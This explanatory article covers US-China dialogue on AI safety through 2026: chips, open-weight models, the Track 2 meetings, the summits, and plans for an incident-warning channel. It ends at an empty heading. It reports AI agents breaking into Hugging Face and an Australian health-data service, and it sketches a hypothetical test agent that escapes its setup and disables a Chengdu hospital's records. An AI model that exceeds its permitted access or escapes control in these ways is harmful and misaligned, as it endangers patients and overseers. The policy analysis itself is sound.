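# US-China Dialogue on AI Safety and the Prospects for Limits on Dual-Use AI

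## Dual-use AI and the two countries that lead in it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is dual-use because many of the abilities that make an AI system valuable in civilian work can also be used in attacks. The United States and China build nearly all of the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models. Each government worries about what the other's systems could do, and about what its own could do in the wrong hands. In 2026 the two governments set up a formal dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. No treaty limits what either country may build. Whether such a limit could work depends largely on how many chips a developer needs, where those chips are, and what the developer has once training ends.

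### From training run to use

Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a convenient example to follow from start to finish. Like its competitors, it is a very large mathematical function that takes in text or images and predicts what comes next, one fragment of text (a token) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, 2.8 trillion numbers that start as random values. In training, chips run text through the model, compare its prediction for each token with the actual token, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning.

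According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, trained its largest model on 33 trillion tokens in the first stage, pre-training. In post-training, it trained separate specialist versions for mathematics, coding and other fields, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. It then merged the specialists by distillation, training a single model on their outputs so that it acquired their abilities.

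Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for pre-training multiplies six by the number of weights active for each token (N) and by the number of tokens (D). DeepSeek's model activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights at a time, which gives

$$6ND = 6 \times (4.9 \times 10^{10}) \times (3.3 \times 10^{13}) \approx 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

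The rule leaves out post-training, which has become a serious omission. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers. Post-training took about 5% of their combined computing in early 2024 and is projected to take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. If the projection is right, counting only pre-training misses most of the effort that goes into a leading American model.

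Ordinary processors are far too slow for any of this. Developers use specialised chips, chiefly from the American company Nvidia, and connect thousands of them in data centres, buildings that supply power, cooling and fast connections. The resulting processing capacity is called compute. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports a deal for K3 to use a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips in the cloud of Alibaba, a Chinese internet company that also invests in Moonshot. Alibaba disputes the type of chip but not the deal. Less ambitious runs need much less compute. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a budget of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia chips for a Korean model with 688 billion weights.

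The developer ends up with a file. In November Moonshot released a successor, K3.1 Pro, for download, and CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, gives its size as about 1.56 terabytes. That works out to a little over half a byte per weight. The file is too large for many home computers but fits on a single portable drive. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

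Running the finished model, which is called inference, takes far fewer chips than training it. K3.1 Pro needs a server with about eight specialised Nvidia cards, according to CafeF. For the original K3, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more chips, which suits a company serving many customers at once. K3's design helps keep costs down because it routes each token through 16 of the model's 896 internal blocks. The model therefore uses only 104 billion weights at a time, though all its weights must be available.

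Moonshot first sold access to K3 through its own apps and an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to Moonshot's servers. On 27 July it published the weights, making K3 an open-weight model. Developers anywhere may now download, run and adapt it, as Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports. Companies that release open-weight models usually still keep the training data and methods private. A company that also keeps its weights private can refuse requests, watch for misuse or cut off customers. Moonshot can now do this only when K3 runs on its own servers.

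### One skill, two uses

Suppose a program stores a visitor's name in a space 64 characters long and never checks the length of the input. A longer input spills into neighbouring memory, and a carefully built one can make the computer run the sender's instructions. Anyone looking for such a flaw, whatever their motive, has to read the code, notice the missing check and build an input that triggers the flaw. The program's maintainer then adds the check and releases a corrected version, or patch, while an attacker uses the input to break in. An AI system that can find the flaw has done most of the job for both of them. A test of that skill cannot measure defensive and offensive ability separately, because both tasks are the same up to this point.

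The two cases differ in who finds the flaw first and what happens afterwards. A patch protects only machines whose owners install it, and an attacker can study the patch to learn where the flaw was. Early access therefore matters a great deal to defenders.

In 2026 Anthropic gave only limited access to Claude Mythos, a model with formidable cyber abilities. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials at first suspected American hype, or a pretext for shutting China out. Later, she writes, they worried that American firms would build powerful cyber tools, withhold them from China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems exposed. The worry is reasonable, because withholding a dual-use tool keeps it from foreign defenders as well as foreign attackers.

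Paul Triolo, in the same forum, suggests that Washington at least consider bringing China under a protective umbrella for defensive uses. But a tool good enough to protect Chinese networks would also find flaws in American ones. The United States could avoid part of this problem by keeping the tool and telling China only about particular flaws, but it would then know about every flaw before China did.

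AI is also dual-use in biology. A model that can design laboratory experiments and explain why a procedure failed speeds up work on vaccines, but some of that help would be useful to a person trying to make a disease agent more harmful. That person would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill, whereas a software attack needs little beyond a computer. However, defence is slower in biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to reach a population than a software patch takes to reach a computer.

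Tencent, another large Chinese internet company, tested its Hy4 model for cyber-attack and biological risks before announcing it in November 2026. It removed material that teaches cyber-attack from the training data, and its security specialists found no outstanding risk in the model's attack abilities. Hy4 scored 30.4 out of 100 on a test of biological experiment design, which CafeF describes as clearly below the leading models, and Tencent said it had seen no sign that the model makes biological harm much easier. These results come from a company testing its own product. The biology score is also awkward to interpret, because a low score reassures safety officials but makes the model less useful to a pharmaceutical company.

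### The United States and China in late 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compete for the lead, and xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. In China, dozens of firms produce competitive systems, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). They include Moonshot, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Some came from other industries. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and the food-delivery company Meituan entered the field only in June 2026, with a model that it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul considers this dispersal a competitive strength, but it seems likely to complicate arms-control negotiations, since Washington could cover most of its frontier development by dealing with a handful of firms, while Beijing would have to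 keep track of dozens.

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models vary by source and date. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a wider gap by late November on an index that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. The article adds that the firm had recently changed its method in ways that somewhat weakened the Chinese models' standing, and that the American laboratories' models had become much more capable. China Daily is a state newspaper, and its figure is hard to reconcile even with DeepSeek's estimate that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier.

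Chips are the main constraint on Chinese AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that power cannot make up for missing chips and memory. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at roughly 16 to one, so the American lead is more certain than its size.

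The United States has barred sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese developers now obtain compute in several ways, all of which have drawbacks.

- They buy from Chinese makers, above all Huawei. By rated speed, which may flatter it, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute inside China, Epoch AI reports. Yet Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.
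- They can apply to buy the H200, an Nvidia chip that Washington has cleared for sale. As of May 2026 Beijing was holding up deliveries itself, amid an internal argument about dependence on American technology.
- They rent capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on this, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases as a result.
- They use smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. (The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that serves as the usual unit of account.) The range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

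Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. On 16 November DeepSeek capped free use of its chatbot because it lacked chips and data centres, according to *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* in South Korea's OhmyNews. The same article quotes Alibaba's chief executive as saying that the company already trains its next models on chips of its own design, though Alibaba has not disclosed how many of these chips it has or how well they perform.

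Both countries depend on a third party here. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, Stanford HAI (2026) notes.

Distillation is another way to save compute. American officials allege that Chinese firms trained their models partly on the outputs of American ones, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration was finding evidence of it, according to Asia Times (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on the practice.

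The leading American developers mostly keep their model weights private, while most of the leading Chinese developers publish theirs. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) cites a government count of more than 10 billion downloads worldwide, and Xinhua puts the Chinese share of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, at 41% over the past year. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state and present openness as a gift to poorer countries. Publishing weights can also make commercial sense, because a firm can still charge for running or customising the model.

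Firms publish model weights by choice and can stop doing so. Alibaba announced in August that it would publish the weights of its top model, Qwen3.8-Max, but three months later it offered the successor by subscription only, without saying whether it would release the weights, as OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* describes. Moonshot also places a condition on K3.1 Pro, requiring very large operators to reach a separate agreement with the company.

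### What governments can agree on

Governments that fear each other's AI can do four quite different things about it, and news coverage tends to run them together.

The United States and China can talk about AI, as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping did in Beijing in May 2026. Such talks commit neither side to anything, but they can correct a mistaken belief about what the other side is building or fears.

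The United States and China can agree to warn each other about AI incidents. If an AI system escapes its developer's control and starts attacking the other country's networks, a prompt warning may keep that country from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. Such an agreement wouldn't limit what either country builds, but both would have to settle in advance what counts as an incident and admit embarrassing failures quickly.

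Restricting uses goes further. Two governments might promise not to aim AI-driven attacks at each other's hospitals or power grids. Both would keep the capability and its civilian benefits, and a breach would be discovered only after an attack, if someone managed to trace it. The protocol of "best practices" that Lee saw under discussion around the May summit would have combined use restrictions with warning, since it covered misuse and cyberattack escalation as well as crisis communication.

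Restricting development means preventing or delaying the creation of certain systems, for instance by capping the size of training runs or banning the training of models that pass some test of attack skill. When an ability is dual-use, this deprives software maintainers and vaccine researchers of the tool as well as attackers. It also requires the most trust. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for slowing frontier development, but only by as much as the American lead over China allows, since otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. An agreement that slowed both countries would remove the need to answer that question, provided each could tell whether the other was complying.

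The standard procedure in arms control is for a country to declare what it holds and for inspectors to verify the declaration. For example, a country without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty tells the International Atomic Energy Agency what nuclear material it holds, how much, and where. Inspectors then count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they left on their last visit. If the declaration lists 100 assemblies and the inspectors find 98, the country must explain the difference. Showing that a declaration is correct is easier than showing that it is complete, because a country may own a plant it hasn't declared. Inspectors can also check a declaration of the chips in a building by counting them. This method doesn't work for model weights, because someone can copy the file and leave the original in place.

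## The talks from 2019 to 2026 and what they produced

American and Chinese experts began to discuss AI and security in 2019, four years before their governments did. Diplomats call such unofficial meetings Track 2 and talks between governments Track 1. A retired general at a Track 2 meeting can't commit his country to anything, but he can try out ideas that a serving official would need permission to mention.

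### The experts' meetings

In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing opened a dialogue on AI and national security. Its best-known participants were John Allen, a retired US Marine general who then headed Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Over years of meetings, the group mostly discussed military AI, including which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons. It also compiled a glossary in both languages. Shared definitions matter because a promise of "human control" over a weapon means little if the English and Chinese words allow different things. In 2026 the two governments could not agree on a name for the technology.

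AI scientists started a separate series in October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Its conveners were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants signed a statement that set five red lines:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
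- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

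Most of these lines restrict what a system can do, whatever its owner intends, which is very strict for dual-use AI. The line on cyberattacks would seem to forbid even a model that a company builds to find weak points in its own network. Words such as "substantially" and "serious" would also need numerical thresholds before anyone could enforce the lines.

The scientists seem to have noticed the second problem. The Beijing statement asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. In Venice in September 2024, the group added that developers should have to demonstrate that their systems stay within the red lines, and it called for independent research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, it asked for red lines that other countries could check. No government has adopted any of these proposals. The Chinese signatories included senior scientists at well-connected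 institutions, so the Chinese government presumably tolerated the talks, but their signatures are not good evidence that it agreed with the statements.

### From Bletchley to Lima

Britain hosted both governments at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, deliberate or accidental, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration imposed no duties. China had wanted a place in international rule-making but got only a partial one, because on the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers on testing models before release.

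Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at an estate in Woodside, California. Biden wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, while Xi objected to American restrictions on technology. They agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI but did not set an agenda or a timetable.

Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written by three Chinese researchers, describes the exchange as in-depth and professional, and lists technological risks and global governance among its subjects. But according to public statements afterwards, the Americans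 had complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The delegations issued no joint text and set no date for another meeting.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in writing that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Fudan researchers see this as a sign that the Geneva dialogue could have expanded to wider strategic questions. Perhaps it could have, but the presidents reached that understanding themselves, two months before Biden left office, and no second round of the Geneva talks followed.

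### Why Geneva had no successor

Fudan University attributes the lack of a second round to the change of government in Washington, saying the two sides never put it on their agenda after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. That is accurate for 2025, but the Biden administration also held no second round in the eight months between Geneva and the inauguration.

The delegations' aims probably explain more. The Americans came to talk about risk and would not bargain over chip controls, which they regarded as a matter of national security. Those controls were the main Chinese grievance, and the Chinese delegation had little to gain from discussing safety alone. The two sides could listen politely to each other's complaints, but neither had anything to offer in return.

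The new administration then ended what momentum the dialogue had left. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office, and in February 2025 the United States declined to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris, which China signed. A trade war followed in the spring. Junmin Wang, a sociologist writing in DigiChina, calls this the lowest point in relations in about half a century. Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, that October. Paul Triolo, writing in the same forum, says its core was a pledge to avoid major escalations, above all over American chip controls and Chinese controls on rare earths. The AI dialogue could lapse without either government having to cancel it or explain why, because the Geneva talks had produced no agreed text and no plan for another meeting.

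### Claude Mythos Preview and the Beijing summit

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 gave both governments a new reason to talk. Lizzi Lee, who describes how Chinese suspicion turned into fear of exposure, believes Mythos created at least part of the momentum in the days before Trump's visit to Beijing, because it moved the discussion from "feel-good governance language" to weaknesses in computer networks. The discussion shifted in Washington too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business before the summit that the previous month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model".

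The timing fits, but Lee is inferring Beijing's motives from outside, and Beijing had other reasons to want a dialogue. The researchers at Fudan University emphasize what they see as Washington's first public acknowledgement that China is a peer in AI. Lee also says that Beijing sees AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, as a chance to leap ahead, and she expects it to pursue regulation and faster deployment together. Fear of Mythos would give China a reason to ask for warnings and access to defensive tools, but it is much weaker evidence that China would accept limits on its own developers.

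Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Bessent, who spoke for the American side on AI, told the broadcaster CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He meant criminals and terrorists, and analysts whom the Fudan researchers cite say the underlying fear was an attack on the global financial system. He also wanted to put American values into AI norms and then "roll those out to the world". Focusing on non-state actors made the subject acceptable to both sides, since neither had to discuss its own military. But a protocol that took Bessent's aim literally would have to restrict open-weight releases, because anyone can download them, and this would conflict with Chinese industry's habit of publishing model weights.

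China wanted recognition and chips. American accounts of whether the two sides discussed chips kept changing. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were not a major topic. Trump first said the subject "didn't come up", then said it did and that something could happen. During the visit, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. American rules required the chips to pass through the United States for testing and the US government to receive a share of the revenue. The Fudan researchers report Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. They call the chip question the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity. By that standard the summit settled little, because Nvidia had delivered none of the chips when they wrote in late May.

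The two governments also gave different accounts of what they had done. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compares the official accounts and finds that Washington promoted deals and Beijing a doctrine (Liu, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, is addressed to American workers, farmers and industry, and opens with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Chinese officials use nearly the same wording but add "respect" before fairness and reciprocity.

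AI was a minor item during Trump's visit to China. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, a summary by two specialists at the Washington research centre, covers trade, Iran and Taiwan but not AI. On his way home Trump said the leaders had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue between the two governments, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Neither side published an agenda.

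Each side suggested that the other needed the talks more. Around the time of the summit, Bessent said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. Over the summer, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the race, particularly after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (summarised in Asia Times, 2026).

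### New York, 20 September

Bessent and Greer met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. This was the eighth round of their trade consultations, and much of it concerned tariffs and a new Board of Trade. On AI, Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The Chinese account, from Xinhua, mentioned discussions of issues "relating to AI" but did not describe any of them.

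Four days later China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue on AI" in New York. The ministry meant the first "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as the full sentence in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) shows. The two countries had met in Geneva two years earlier, but the foreign ministry and the National Security Council handled that meeting, and New York was the first for the trade negotiators.

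The two governments have fairly consistently treated the 2026 talks as new. Guo spoke in May of launching a dialogue, and in November Bessent called it "a new dialogue with China". The Fudan researchers, however, describe the talks as a resumption of the Geneva process. Their reading has some merit, since the subject and the two countries are the same, but no text ties the new talks to anything said in Geneva.

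### The Washington texts

At the end of Xi's visit, the White House released its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese version followed on Saturday. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the American wording. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) summarises the outcome in the Chinese terms, which are translated here.

| | White House | Chinese terms |
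|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "super intelligence" or "SI" | artificial intelligence |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-US artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | by November | in November |
| Warning arrangement | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | communication channel for AI-related incidents |

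Apart from the name, the two versions match closely, and both pair risks with benefits. Both also use the word "next" for the coming meeting, which makes sense only if the New York session was the first. They differ slightly on timing, as a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. The difference has no practical importance because no meeting took place that month.

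The two sides disagree about what to call AI. The White House announced that they had agreed on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. Reuters reported in September that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term. Chinese officials, however, still say "AI". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that on 28 September Guo spoke of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" and said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing the technology.

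Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, but the White House uses it for AI in general. The difference could matter if the two sides ever write detailed rules. If an ordinary coding agent damaged a Chinese bank's network, for example, an official who wanted to avoid reporting the incident could say that the system was nowhere near superintelligent. A one-line definition would remove the ambiguity, but neither government has published one.

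The texts commit the parties to a meeting and a channel. They do not define an incident or restrict any model, test or training run. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The channel itself may be less settled than the White House wording implies. By November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* was describing an agreement "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism whose scope and operation remained unclear.

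### Shenzhen and the session promised for November

Bessent raised expectations before the presidents' third meeting of the year. In a speech at a dinner in New York on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xie Feng, China's ambassador, also spoke at the dinner. In iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), all the specific proposals are Bessent's, and Xie's remarks on technology express only a general wish for wider cooperation in trade, science and culture.

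Six days after the speech, the Trump administration tightened its restrictions on Chinese firms' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi nevertheless met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi urged Trump to cooperate on averting AI security risks and on keeping the technology "under human control", according to a Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

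*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news aggregator BigGo Finance, goes further, reporting that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The official record does not support the phrase. The Chinese readout calls for coordination and human control but describes no guardrails that the two sides had adopted. The nearest American equivalent is Trump's remark to reporters on 20 November that the leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He had earlier told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He didn't say what the guardrails were. Until one of the governments publishes a text, the evidence shows only that Trump and Xi talked about safety and liked the idea of cooperating on it.

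The September texts had also promised a working session, which was separate from the leaders' meeting. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, published by the Taiwanese news site UDN two days after the leaders' meeting, gives 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue and says that both sides had confirmed it. It also says that the two teams had been working out the agenda and the list of participants online and in person. That report is the only source for the date. The session had not taken place by 24 November, when Caixin still described it as due that month, and whether it took place on the 27th remains unconfirmed.

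The presidents agreed in Shenzhen that their officials would draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), and they expected to meet again in Miami in December. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's security centre told the Straits Times that such frequent meetings pay off if officials become able to settle more disputes without the presidents. There is little sign of that on AI so far, since nearly every advance in 2026 came within days of a presidential meeting.

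### Trade officials in charge

The choice of negotiators is the clearest change since Geneva. Bessent leads for the United States on relations with China generally, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and he and He Lifeng chaired the AI session in New York. They were chosen partly because David Sacks, who had run White House AI policy, left that post for an advisory role in March 2026, and because the trade teams were already talking.

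The arrangement has three advantages. A vice premier and a Treasury secretary can settle matters that the officials in Geneva would have had to refer to their superiors. They also meet regularly for other reasons, so the AI talks do not depend on someone arranging a special conference, which is more or less why the Geneva process ended. Bessent also has something to trade, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. He can therefore discuss both safety and chips, the subject China cares about most.

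That last advantage is also the main danger, because when AI safety is negotiated alongside tariffs and chips, either government can withhold safety talks to gain something on the other issues. The trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027. A government protesting against a new chip rule could postpone a meeting on AI with little harm to itself, and a warning channel is of little use if governments stop using it whenever relations are bad. The November rule was a modest test, and the Shenzhen meeting still went ahead. But Beijing had only threatened countermeasures at that point, so a harder test may still come.

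The people with the relevant knowledge work elsewhere. An exchange on how to test models needs the people who test them, and many of the American testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Bessent had publicly faulted that department in November for failing to blacklist a company linked to alleged chip smuggling. The armed forces hold their own talks. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month. If an AI system appeared to be attacking a military network, the officers who had to interpret the attack would be in different talks from the people running the AI dialogue.

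Bessent's comments on the competition show how little room he has to negotiate. In the CNBC interview in which he welcomed the understanding on military AI, he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his view that the competition would not affect the understanding. That may be true of a promise about military decisions, which does not require either side to give up its lead, but the same view would be much harder to maintain about a limit on development.

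The trade channel seems useful for getting meetings held but poorly suited to settling technical questions. The two sides could keep its advantages and reduce some of its drawbacks by giving engineers and military officers a standing place in Bessent and He's talks, and by agreeing to keep the incident channel open whatever happens to tariffs.

### What rivals can safely share

Engineers who join the talks need to know which topics they may discuss. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem, with the United States and China as its main case. It starts from the premise that "AI safety" is too broad to approve or reject as a whole, because the risks of joint research depend on the topic. Such research can help a rival build dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give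 the rival an opportunity to do harm.

They conclude that two areas look suitable: verification (methods by which one party could check another's claims about its AI) and shared protocols (agreed procedures for handling risky systems). A method for checking a claim about a data centre does not make anyone's model more capable, and it is more useful when both sides understand and trust it. A procedure can be public without revealing anything about the systems to which a laboratory applies it.

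Testing for dangerous capabilities, one of the subjects that Bessent hopes to discuss, is riskier to share information about. For a test of whether a model can help design a biological agent, the two governments could agree on procedures. Developers would have to run the test before release, testers would first remove the model's safeguards to measure its full capabilities, and someone outside the product team would sign off the result. Sharing the questions and the marking scheme would be more dangerous, because good questions identify the hard steps in making a weapon and the marking scheme contains the answers. Sharing scores also carries some risk. From a detailed breakdown of where a model fails, a rival would learn where its own model is ahead, and an attacker might learn which systems are worth stealing.

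Some safety techniques, such as methods that get a model to follow instructions more reliably, reduce accidents but also make the model a better product and more useful to an army or a hacker. American officials who want to preserve a lead would have reason not to share such techniques with China, even if they wanted Chinese models to be safer. The drawback of withholding them is that an accident with a Chinese model could harm Americans.

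A dialogue that began with procedures could therefore cover a lot before it reached sensitive material. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin in November, proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That fits the approach of Bucknall and colleagues, because two governments can compare the duties they place on developers without exchanging models or test questions. The comparison would be awkward for both, since the United States would have to explain how far, if at all, it is willing to bind its companies, and China would have to say what a developer must establish before it publishes weights that it cannot recall.

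## How an incident channel would work

By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel they had agreed on in September, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Their reasons for wanting a channel are clearer. During 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-data service. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) gives the growing number of incidents with frontier systems as one reason the two countries should not have gone so long without official talks. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*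 (2026) treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that rivals take to avoid misreading each other.

A hypothetical case shows how many people would have to act before a warning arrived. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that looks for software flaws. A setup mistake lets the agent reach the open internet, where it enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and disables the patient records. Doctors postpone operations, and ambulances go to other hospitals. The hospital's engineers can see that the break-in came from abroad, but they can't tell whether it was a test gone wrong or a deliberate attack.

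### What the company notices and reports

A company can report an incident only after someone there notices it. A developer that runs its own model can record what its agents do, so an engineer who checked the records would probably find an intrusion. But the engineer needs a reason to check, and an agent that has just found a flaw may appear to be doing its job. Detection is harder with open-weight models. If the agent runs on a copy of Kimi K3 on a rented server, Moonshot can't see what it does, and only the people running the copy can report the intrusion. Since most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, Beijing may learn less from its developers than Washington could from American ones.

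The company then has to tell its government. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, describes reporting as still underdeveloped in both countries. The paper sets out provisional proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

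An incident channel could build on existing rules. A 2025 California law gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is far too slow for an incident at a hospital, and the report goes to the state rather than the federal government. China's cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines of one hour for operators of critical infrastructure and four hours for most other network operators. However, they mainly apply to whoever runs the damaged network. Beijing would therefore hear about the Chengdu hospital quickly, but it might hear much later, or never, about a Chinese AI agent that had damaged a hospital in Ohio.

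A company also has reasons to keep quiet. Admitting that its agent shut down a foreign hospital could bring lawsuits or prosecution, and its lawyers will want to establish the facts before anyone tells the US government.

Elmgren and Koh would start building the channel anyway, because waiting for mature reporting systems could take too long. That seems right, as long as neither government assumes that the other knows everything its own companies know.

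### Deciding whether to warn

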